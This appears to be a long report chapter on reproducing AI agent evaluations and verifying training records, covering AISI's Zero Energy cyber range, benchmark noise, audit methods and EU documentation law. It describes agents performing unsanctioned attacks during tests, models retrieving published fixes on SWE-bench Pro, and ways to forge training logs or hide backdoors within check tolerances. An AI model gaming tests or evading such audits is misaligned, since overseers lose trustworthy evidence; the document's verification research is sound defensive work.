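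Safeguards can also leave some tasks without a score. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up AI infrastructure, Claude Opus 5.5 received scores on only 10 of 20 tasks because a safety filter ended its attempts at the others. Its average over those 10 tasks can't be compared with another model's average over all 20, and counting the other 10 as failures would mostly measure the effect of the filter.

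Sometimes language models simulate the entire environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one such evaluation after incidents in which agents attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. To repeat such a test, a later tester needs the version and instructions of both the simulating model and the agent.

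The record also needs a rule for counting runs that break or never finish. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on repairing servers and networks, retries a run without penalty if the setup fails before the agent starts. Once the agent has started, every run counts, even if the agent breaks its environment so badly that the grading program can't run. Such a run scores zero, so an agent can't get a second try by causing damage. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, treats runs that never finish as workflow failures rather than agent failures. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 30 fail and 10 never finish. The success rate is 60% if the unfinished runs count as failures and 67% if they are excluded.

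Missing tasks have a similar effect. According to Epoch AI, when OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set.

These entries are of little use if nobody can connect them. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found 28 prompts on which both systems it studied failed, but the records were not enough to determine whether the tasks were too hard or lacked something the agents needed. It recommends giving every run an identifier that links its prompt, output, trace, score, configuration and resource use.

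### The Zero Energy result

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. In December 2026 AISI, a government body, reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had planted no weakness for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network had gone through threat modelling and a security review.

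AISI published enough about the test conditions to support a narrower and more useful conclusion than the headline alone might suggest. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that these models can break into any well-defended company.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would have been 92%.

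*Model and safeguards.* Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a preliminary version of the model between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, and switched off the cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the model is capable of, but give little evidence of what an ordinary subscriber can get it to do. Anyone who repeated the test through OpenAI's public service would be testing a different system.

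*Starting access.* The agents began without login credentials for the company's network. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines. AISI regards this as roughly equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence about what the models can do from inside, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately next time.

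This error also shows why the record has to describe the network as it ran. Someone who rebuilt Zero Energy from the design documents would have built the intended router and might have measured a lower success rate without knowing why.

The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team time to react. Zorz also reports that one group of Windows security features was off because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and that the security patches dated from before September 2026.

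Other conditions have a less obvious effect. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search.

Whether a run succeeds can depend on its time and token budget. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, and a 24-hour limit would have stopped at least six of its 11 successful runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap at that number would have turned about half of its successes into failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also specific to its budget, and AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

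The agents succeeded if they gained administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. They did not have to steal anything, cause damage or keep their access.

These conditions support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off and roughly the access an initial foothold provides, can usually take over a small, fairly well-secured but unmonitored network for a few hundred dollars or less. That is still a large advance. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or human help could improve it.

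The size of the advance is harder to state. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier and easier AISI range, did so in three of ten attempts and finished 22 of its 32 steps on average. These figures can't be compared directly with the Zero Energy results, because AISI has not yet published results for Anthropic's models on that range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, but each evaluator decided for itself what counts as "hardened". A reader would need the configuration of both environments to tell whether the findings conflict.

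### How much the environment changes a score

AISI changed several conditions at once, so its result can't show how much each one mattered. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* isolates one of them. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded these amounts, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them briefly.

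Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks with six levels of resources. Under strict enforcement, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. With three times the specified resources, they ended 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the agents whose containers had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. With no limit, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

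Most of that gain came above the threefold level, where the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Each avoided crash can add at most one success, so at least about 2 points must have come from agents solving tasks in ways that tighter limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of Python packages. With little memory, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematical code themselves and need much less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which model looks better.

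The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten tries each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction across its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but did not measure this.

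Anthropic recommends that test designers specify both the amount of each resource guaranteed to a task and a higher limit at which the container is killed. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where each task is worth 1.1 points, a 3-point lead on a single pass is a difference of about three tasks.

Agent scores vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score from a single try per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A gain of 2 or 3 points, measured from one run of each version, is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even on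 identical machines.

### What transcripts reveal

Repeating a test reduces random error but does not correct a flaw that affects every run. Reviewers usually have to read transcripts to find such flaws. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming software, built an agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The agent classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes as cases where the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. The fixes were available because the test uses real bugs that programmers have already repaired.

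Cursor then sealed the project's version history, restricted internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These restrictions widened the gap between the two models from 12.4 to 19.0 points.

Opus's score would have dropped to about 32% if it had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it retrieved a fix, but it could evidently solve most of them without help. The drop may not be entirely due to copying, because restricting the internet can also block documentation that an honest programmer would use. The 63% figure comes from an AI auditor, and having people check a random sample of transcripts would show how reliable it is.

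The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from a detailed audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A broken task can make a model look weaker by rejecting correct solutions, for example because its tests require a function name that the instructions don't give. It can also make a model look stronger by accepting wrong solutions. OpenAI notes that such flaws can distort safety cases, which often depend on a model being unable to do something. A developer who relies on a low score should therefore read the failed runs especially carefully.

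*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that searches for contradictions between a task's description, reference solution, environment and scoring code. The paper's findings suggest that some agents that seemed inefficient were struggling with defective tasks. Such automated checks are increasingly necessary because nobody can read every transcript when a single run uses tens of millions of tokens. Developers should keep even unread transcripts, since a later reviewer may have better tools or know about a flaw to look for.

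### Preserving the environment

The simplest way to preserve a test environment is to save its container image and refer to it by hash, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. Saving only the recipe for building the image is not enough, since a rebuild may download newer package versions. Some tests need a full virtual machine because a container shares the host's kernel. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop programs, starts each run from a virtual machine snapshot so that every agent begins with the same files and open windows.

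Outside services are harder to preserve. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots, mocks (small programs that imitate a service) and recorded tool outputs. WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, takes the first approach, using self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum, that testers can reset. Recorded outputs take less work, but they cover only the calls that an earlier agent made. If a new agent searches for something else, there is no recorded answer to return, so recordings are better for replaying an old run than for testing a new model.

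Researchers also need to keep records for copies of a service. The study of test-time computation mentioned above used four replica servers for half of its 160 workflow runs, with the same image, data and resource limits as the original, and logged which server each run used. If one replica turned out to be faulty, the researchers could exclude only its runs.

Test developers also need to correct mistakes without making old results useless. *BC-Bench* gives version numbers to its dataset, execution environment and agent harnesses. Readers can then see which results are comparable, and the developers do not have to rerun every model after a minor update.

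Inspect, an open-source testing framework that AISI released in 2024, writes a structured log file for each evaluation. The file records the task, model, settings, limits, code revision and package versions, along with the messages, tool calls, scores, token use and errors for every sample. Because the format is consistent, a reviewer can search thousands of runs for a particular command, or apply a corrected grader to the saved transcripts without running the agent again. The log does not contain the container image, so testers must store it separately. If a grader inspects the final environment, testers also need a saved copy of that environment to regrade the run.

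Reporting checklists are meant to stop developers from keeping these details but leaving them out of their reports. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers how a test relates to a threat, how it was built and scored, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and how the results compare with a baseline such as human experts. It includes a three-page template. Its first version concerns chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer reporting on something like Zero Energy would have to add descriptions of the network, permissions and defenders.

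The US standards agency NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. The voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Their main benefit is that they make omissions visible. A reader is more likely to notice a blank next to "network access" than the same omission in a smoothly written paragraph.

### Publishing tasks or keeping them secret

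A more complete public record is easier to misuse. Published tasks can leak into training data, and agents with internet access can look up the answers during the test. In cybersecurity, a published environment also gives attackers somewhere to practise, and the transcripts of successful runs may contain methods that work on real companies' software.

Public tests can lose their value quickly. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap could come from training data that discussed the older flaws or from the newer tasks being harder, and the two scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

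One way to limit leakage is to keep the test set private and publish only the results. To test a hosted model, the owner still has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, so the developer must agree not to train on them. A bigger drawback is that outsiders can't find mistakes in the tasks. If SWE-Bench Pro had been entirely secret, its owners might have been the only people able to discover that many of its tasks were broken.

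Escrow reduces this problem. The tester deposits the image, tasks, graders and transcripts with an independent organisation, which releases them to approved reviewers or on an agreed date. If the tester publishes a hash of the deposit, reviewers can confirm that nobody has changed it. The organisation also needs working copies of the harness and any licensed software, or reviewers won't be able to start the environment.

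In restricted review, selected outsiders examine the tasks in confidence, as MLCommons allows for its jailbreak prompts. A reviewer who reads a random sample of transcripts and reruns a few tasks can catch most serious faults, but the public has to trust the choice of reviewers. The effort is easier to justify for tests that inform decisions about releasing a dangerous model than for ordinary programming benchmarks.

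There is much more reason to keep tasks, solutions and transcripts secret than test conditions. AISI disclosed the missing defenders, the disabled Windows features, the age of the patches and the router mistake. Readers need these details to interpret the result, and publishing them would not give the next model a solution to the range. Developers can similarly publish their limits, network policy, number of runs and rules for failed runs at almost no risk.

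Tasks can be published later, once a test has served its purpose, with any attack methods held back until the affected companies have fixed the flaws. Zero Energy may not have reached that point, even though two models have solved it every time. AISI intends to run other developers' models on it, and those results would be hard to interpret if the models had already trained on the solution.

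## Checking that the records are true

Developers and testers write all the records described so far, and they can make mistakes or lie. A developer that trained on pirated books can leave them out of the manifest, and one that crossed a legal compute threshold can shorten the log. The checks that need the fewest resources detect only edits made after a record is written. Others can show that a calculation took place, but they need far more.

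### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

A digital signature is the simplest protection. The developer hashes a file and combines the hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this file. If someone changes even one character of the file, the check fails.

A signature does not stop developers from editing their own records and signing them again. To rule this out, they have to give a hash of each record to someone else, such as an auditor or a public timestamping service, before anyone has a reason to change the record.

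A training log grows for months, and a *hash chain* ties its entries together. Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the developer changes entry 500 of 10,000, hash 500 and every later hash change too. An auditor who holds only the last hash can therefore detect an edit anywhere in the log.

For a dataset, a *Merkle tree* lets an auditor check one document without seeing the others. With eight documents, the developer builds it as follows:

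1. Hash each document, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. Join neighbouring hashes and hash each pair, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise for h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. Do the same with these four hashes, which gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈.
4. Hash these two together to get a single hash, called the root, and publish it.

The developer can prove that document 3 belongs to the dataset by giving the auditor the document and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and then h₅₆₇₈, and compares the result with the published root. This proof needs three extra hashes for a dataset of eight documents, and one more each time the dataset doubles. For 15 billion documents, it needs 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. An ordinary Merkle tree can't show that a document is absent, so an auditor looking for pirated books still has to search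 the whole dataset.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines these tools in a training ledger. The ledger starts with a Merkle root for the dataset and a hash of the initial weights. The entry for each recorded step contains the documents used, the test results and a hash of the new weights. A hash chain links the entries.

Xu and colleagues point out that the ledger protects the record but doesn't show that the training happened as described. A developer can write a false entry, hash it and add it to a valid chain. In their design, the ledger's root also covers the documents' identifiers rather than their text, so unless the identifiers depend on the text, someone could replace a document without changing the root.

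### Rerunning random segments

To find out whether the entries are true, a checker has to repeat some of the work. This requires a *training transcript*, the full record of a run's data, code, settings and checkpoints. A spot check then works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, code and settings.
2. During training, the developer saves a full checkpoint after every segment of, say, 100 steps, and records the order of the data.
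3. After training, the developer publishes a Merkle root that covers all the checkpoints and records.
4. Only then does the checker draw some segments at random.
5. For each one, the checker loads the checkpoint at its start, reruns the steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end.

A developer who knew in advance which segments would be drawn could compute those honestly and invent the rest. The random numbers used for the draw should therefore come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public beacon that publishes new ones at regular intervals. The checker also has to confirm that each segment starts from the final weights of the previous one, and that the last segment ends at the released model. Otherwise, the developer could present pieces of different runs as a single run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls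 a "glue-ing" attack.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checker reruns k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of a training run's segments have false records, repeating 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. This probability does not depend on the length of the run, so the same 300 checks repeat 3% of a run with 10,000 segments but 0.3% of a run with 100,000. Shorter segments take less compute to check but require more storage. A full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so 10,000 checkpoints would take up about ten petabytes.

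If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to rerun 9,500 segments, nearly the whole run. Even one false segment matters because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Spot checks are therefore good evidence that a developer did most of the training as described, but weak evidence that nobody made a small unrecorded change. They cannot detect poisoned documents that the developer lists in the manifest, because the rerun will match the record. Finding those documents requires searching the data.

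To check the log of a safety test, a checker can draw 300 saved replies at random and rerun the model to try to reproduce them. If the developer invented 1% of the replies, the draw will probably include at least one of them. The rerun can expose an invented reply only if the developer fixed the seeds before the test and ran the model deterministically. If the seeds weren't fixed in advance, a developer could also ask the same question repeatedly and save only a refusal, and the rerun wouldn't reveal this because the model really did produce the saved reply.

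### Looking where something seems wrong

Checkers can try to improve their odds by concentrating on suspicious steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) tests this for a client who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. The company uses LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. At every step, the company records the loss and the size of the weight update, and commits to these numbers along with the batch and the state of the model.

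ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how unusual the two numbers are. It makes about 80% of its checks on the most unusual 15% of steps and picks the rest at random from the remaining steps. The ranking only affects which steps are checked, and a step fails only if its rerun doesn't match the record.

In one trial, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The checker drew ten steps to rerun. It accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the company had reported an update of size zero but the rerun gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there, before it reached the skipped update, which a separate targeted check caught. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. That share is high because a handful of checks covers much of such a short run.

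On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of drawing a false step, then timed audits of that size:

| False steps in a run of 100 | Checks with purely random draws | Checks with ReplayAudit's ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with four times the agreed learning rate | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with four times the agreed learning rate | 20 | 6 | −67% |
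| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates was among the most unusual 15% of steps, so most of the checks went to the wrong steps. The savings also depend on information a real checker lacks, because the team set the number of checks using the known positions of the false steps. A dishonest company can make a false step look ordinary because it writes the reported numbers itself. The dependable part of the method is therefore checking steps chosen at random from the whole run.

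### Hiding inside the tolerance

A spot check needs a rule for when two results count as the same. Rounding makes reruns differ slightly even when nobody cheats, so most checkers accept small differences, and someone who cheats can exploit that margin.

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the checker accepts each one if its final weights are within one unit of the rerun's. If honest errors point in random directions, they largely cancel and add up to about √10,000 = 100 units. A cheat who pushes the weights one unit in the same direction in every segment moves the model by 10,000 units, and every segment still passes. This example is simplified, because later training can amplify or undo either kind of change, but it shows why a margin that looks harmless for one segment may not be for a whole run.

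*Proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known early scheme for checking training records, though it has weaknesses. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), they were the first to formalise how a developer could prove that it had done the computation needed to train a model. The developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. The checker then reruns some of the intervals and measures how far the resulting weights are from the logged ones. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

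Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged valid logs with much less computation. Their forger has the final model but no training history, so they make up intermediate checkpoints, then adjust data points until training on them seems to lead from each checkpoint to the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found further weaknesses and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning. Requiring the developer to publish a hash of the dataset before training stops a forger from adjusting the data afterwards, but the check still allows a margin of error.

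*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often fabricated runs go undetected. The tests used three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, none of them a language model. SciCheck first compares statistics of the submitted run with those of a run that the checker trains independently, then reruns ten random segments of 50 steps each.

A forger can copy the statistics from genuine training, and no statistical detector did much better than chance at telling the resulting records from honest ones. SciCheck detected fabrication mainly by rerunning segments of the training. It caught every case when half the run was fabricated, but when 10% was fabricated, it accepted between 31% and 47% of the runs, depending on the type of network. The chance that ten segments all miss a 10% fabrication is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so most of these failures come from drawing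 only ten segments. For a 95% chance of detection, the checker would need to draw 29.

In one case, SciCheck passed a partly forged segment because its error limit was too loose. SciCheck divides the distance between the rerun's final weights and the recorded ones by the distance the weights moved during the rerun. A perfect match scores 0, and a segment that the forger never computed scores 1. In one image model, the forger computed the first 35 steps of a segment and faked the other 15. The segment scored 0.58 and passed because the limit was 0.65. The checker sets the limit at ten times the largest error in its own honest reruns, and that error was large because the software for image models did not give repeatable results.

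SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the checker trains a reference run. The spot check itself took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The chance of catching someone who tampered with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, was only 1.5% to 12%.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make the margin too small to exploit. They rerun honest training on ten types of GPU and measure how much the results differ. OVIG compares *gradients*, the adjustments that training would make to each weight next, instead of the weights themselves. It sorts the differences by size and checks them against a separate limit at each of about 20 percentiles, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. In most tests, the limits were three times the largest honest differences.

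To test these limits, the researchers simulated an attacker who knows the rules and adds as much harmful change as will still pass. The attacker tries to flip particular predictions of Qwen3-4B, and the researchers trained about 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. Without any check, the attack worked 86% of the time. When the checker measured only a single distance, as in proof-of-learning, the attack never worked if results were compared after every step, but it worked 31% of the time with intervals of 400 steps and every time with intervals of 2,000. Differences that arise without cheating build up over longer intervals, so the checker has to allow a larger margin. With OVIG's limits, the attack failed at every interval length.

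Longer intervals between checkpoints also save storage. Su and colleagues estimate that the checkpoints for a run of a million steps would take up 90.6 terabytes if the developer saved one after every step, and about 46 gigabytes if it saved one every 2,000 steps. With 5% of the intervals checked, OVIG adds 14.3% to the amount of computation.

The attack's failure rate applies only to intervals that the checkers open. In this example they open 25 of 500, so an attacker who tampers with a single interval has a 95% chance of avoiding a check. To compensate, OVIG requires the company doing the training to pay a deposit, about $493 in this example, and the company loses some or all of it if a check fails. This can deter a company from cutting corners to save on computing, but someone determined to plant a backdoor may accept the risk. The limits may also need to be remeasured after a large change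 to the model, software or hardware.

### Requiring an exact match

If a rerun gives exactly the same bits, the checker needs no margin for error. ReplayAudit takes this approach by requiring the checker to use the same type of GPU and the same software. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 rerun steps matched exactly. Hashing and saving the records made each step less than 1% longer, but deterministic arithmetic also slowed training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the total slowdown ranged from 13% on short texts to 50% on longer ones.

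*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that can be repeated without matching hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step, bit for bit, on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips or ordinary processors. The software fixes the order of every sum and makes all chips round the same way. It also computes each random number from the seed and a position, because different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. The software hashed the model's state at every step of the run, and Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

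No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Gensyn asks many people to check different steps. At the speed the team measured on one server, a single H100 GPU would take about a day to repeat 100 steps, so about 850 people with one GPU each could check the entire run in a day. Checking every step would catch an undeclared document that spot checks could miss, because even one such document would change the bits of the result. It can't show that the declared documents are harmless.

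Exactness made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and the model was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable one, OLMo 2 1B. To limit the slowdown, the team trained with 8-bit integers, and the final loss was noticeably worse than in a 16-bit comparison run. Donaghy and colleagues also describe their arithmetic library as proprietary, so for now volunteers have to rely partly on software from the developer they are checking.

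Su and colleagues compared OVIG with an alternative that keeps ordinary arithmetic but records how the original run rounded its numbers, so the checker can round the same way. They estimate that the alternative needs more than 1,000 times as much storage as OVIG, even when the developer trains only a small part of the model.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

All these reruns require the developer to show the checker its weights and data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer commits to the weights with a kind of hash, then rewrites the calculation as equations between polynomials. The proof shows that these equations hold at random points the developer could not predict. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false calculation almost certainly fails this check.

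Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. In a comparison from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest model with a proof of actual training steps was an image network with 10.1 million parameters. The proof system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per step, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days. Many current language models are thousands of times larger and train for many more steps.

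Proofs of fine-tuning with LoRA take less computation than proofs of full training because LoRA trains only a small set of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, or about five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. These proofs replace some of the model's functions with approximations that are easier to prove.

zkLLMPoT proves how a finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Despite its name, it does not prove how the developer trained the model. The developer can't prepare for the test or swap in a safer model, and the auditor never sees the weights. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They obtained these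 figures by timing the parts of the calculation separately on artificial numbers and adding up the times. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour for the largest model, but the developer has to do it only once.

The proof could help with safety claims, but it answers a narrower question than most safety tests do. It can show how likely the model is to produce a given refusal. To prove a refusal rate, a developer would also have to prove how the model generated every reply and how the judge scored it. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the released version.

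### Secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that runs a program isolated from the rest of the computer. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. A developer could use an attestation to show that a training run used code and data with particular hashes and produced a particular checkpoint. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, stress that such a system can confirm which website a program got its data from, but not whether the data are correct.

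This method suits much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs do, because the chip performs the ordinary calculation and needs no lengthy proof. The number of chips, and links between chips, that the protection covers limits the size of the model. The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical security. Anyone who extracts the chip's private key can forge its statements, and Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI programs running in protected hardware.

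Attestation could show whether a developer ran its safety tests on the model that it released. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested running the evaluation in a protected environment and confirming that the code and weights match those in use. They expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

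Researchers have proposed stronger hardware for that purpose, called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. It would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips. If only a few such chips are available, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using them only to evaluate finished models. It also points out that the chips provide no information about data centres without them.

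### Checking agreements between countries

Governments that agree to limit AI training would also need to check that records are true, with less trust and more at stake than companies have. Scher and Thiergart describe how two countries could check that neither is secretly training a model above an agreed size. Each data centre would keep a compute log, much like the one Dean and Larsen propose for companies. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work and calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a banned run.

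Neither country would give the other its weights and data for these reruns, so the reruns would take place in a data centre that both sides trust to be secure enough not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The centre would also need the same chips and software as the original data centres, or arithmetic like OPEN-1B's, so that neither government has a margin to exploit.

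Spot checks are better at catching a banned training run than at finding backdoors, because a large run is hard to confine to a few segments. If a government disguised a banned run as permitted work and this made 5% of the declared segments false, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

A government might invent a workload that gives the right result when repeated, so a matching rerun is not always enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore adds conditions that genuine work should meet. For example, the order of the training data must be verifiably random, and the code must have the structure of a real training program. If inspectors replace the data or the weights, the result should change as expected. Any model that a country runs on a large scale also needs a declared training history.

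Reruns can test only the work that a country declares. To detect undeclared work inside a known data centre, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving the building. The operator must later show that the declared work accounts for this traffic. The design is still schematic and does not address whether the declared work is allowed.

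Secret data centres are harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could also prevent them from efficiently training a large model together, while still letting them answer users' requests. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could expose violations that the technical checks miss. Most of the technical methods would take years to develop, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for them, so governments with enough political will could start with inspections.

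## What the law requires developers to document

The European Union and California now have binding rules on what developers of large models must document, and a few other governments have narrower ones. These rules mostly require descriptions, which regulators and customers can learn something from but which are not enough on their own to rebuild a model or repeat a safety test.

### The EU's technical documentation

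The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large language models offered in the EU. Its documentation duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists four duties. Developers must:

- keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models;
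- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Below that threshold, the developer of an open model can release its weights without documenting the training settings.

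*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including the architecture, the training methods and the reasons for key choices, the origin and amount of the data, the computation used and the energy consumed. The annex doesn't specify how precise any of this must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide drafted by independent experts, provides a Model Documentation Form that specifies a length or precision for many entries and marks who may see each one. In the table, "product builders" are the companies that build on the model.

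| Entry | What the developer writes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | names, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | AI Office, national authorities, product builders |
| Authenticity | hash of the released files, or the web address of a hosted model | AI Office, national authorities |
| Architecture | general description, about 20 words | all three |
| Parameters | number to two significant figures | AI Office (the others see a range) |
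| Training process | main stages and methods, about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Reasons for key choices | about 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Kinds of data source | tick boxes, such as web crawling or user data | all three |
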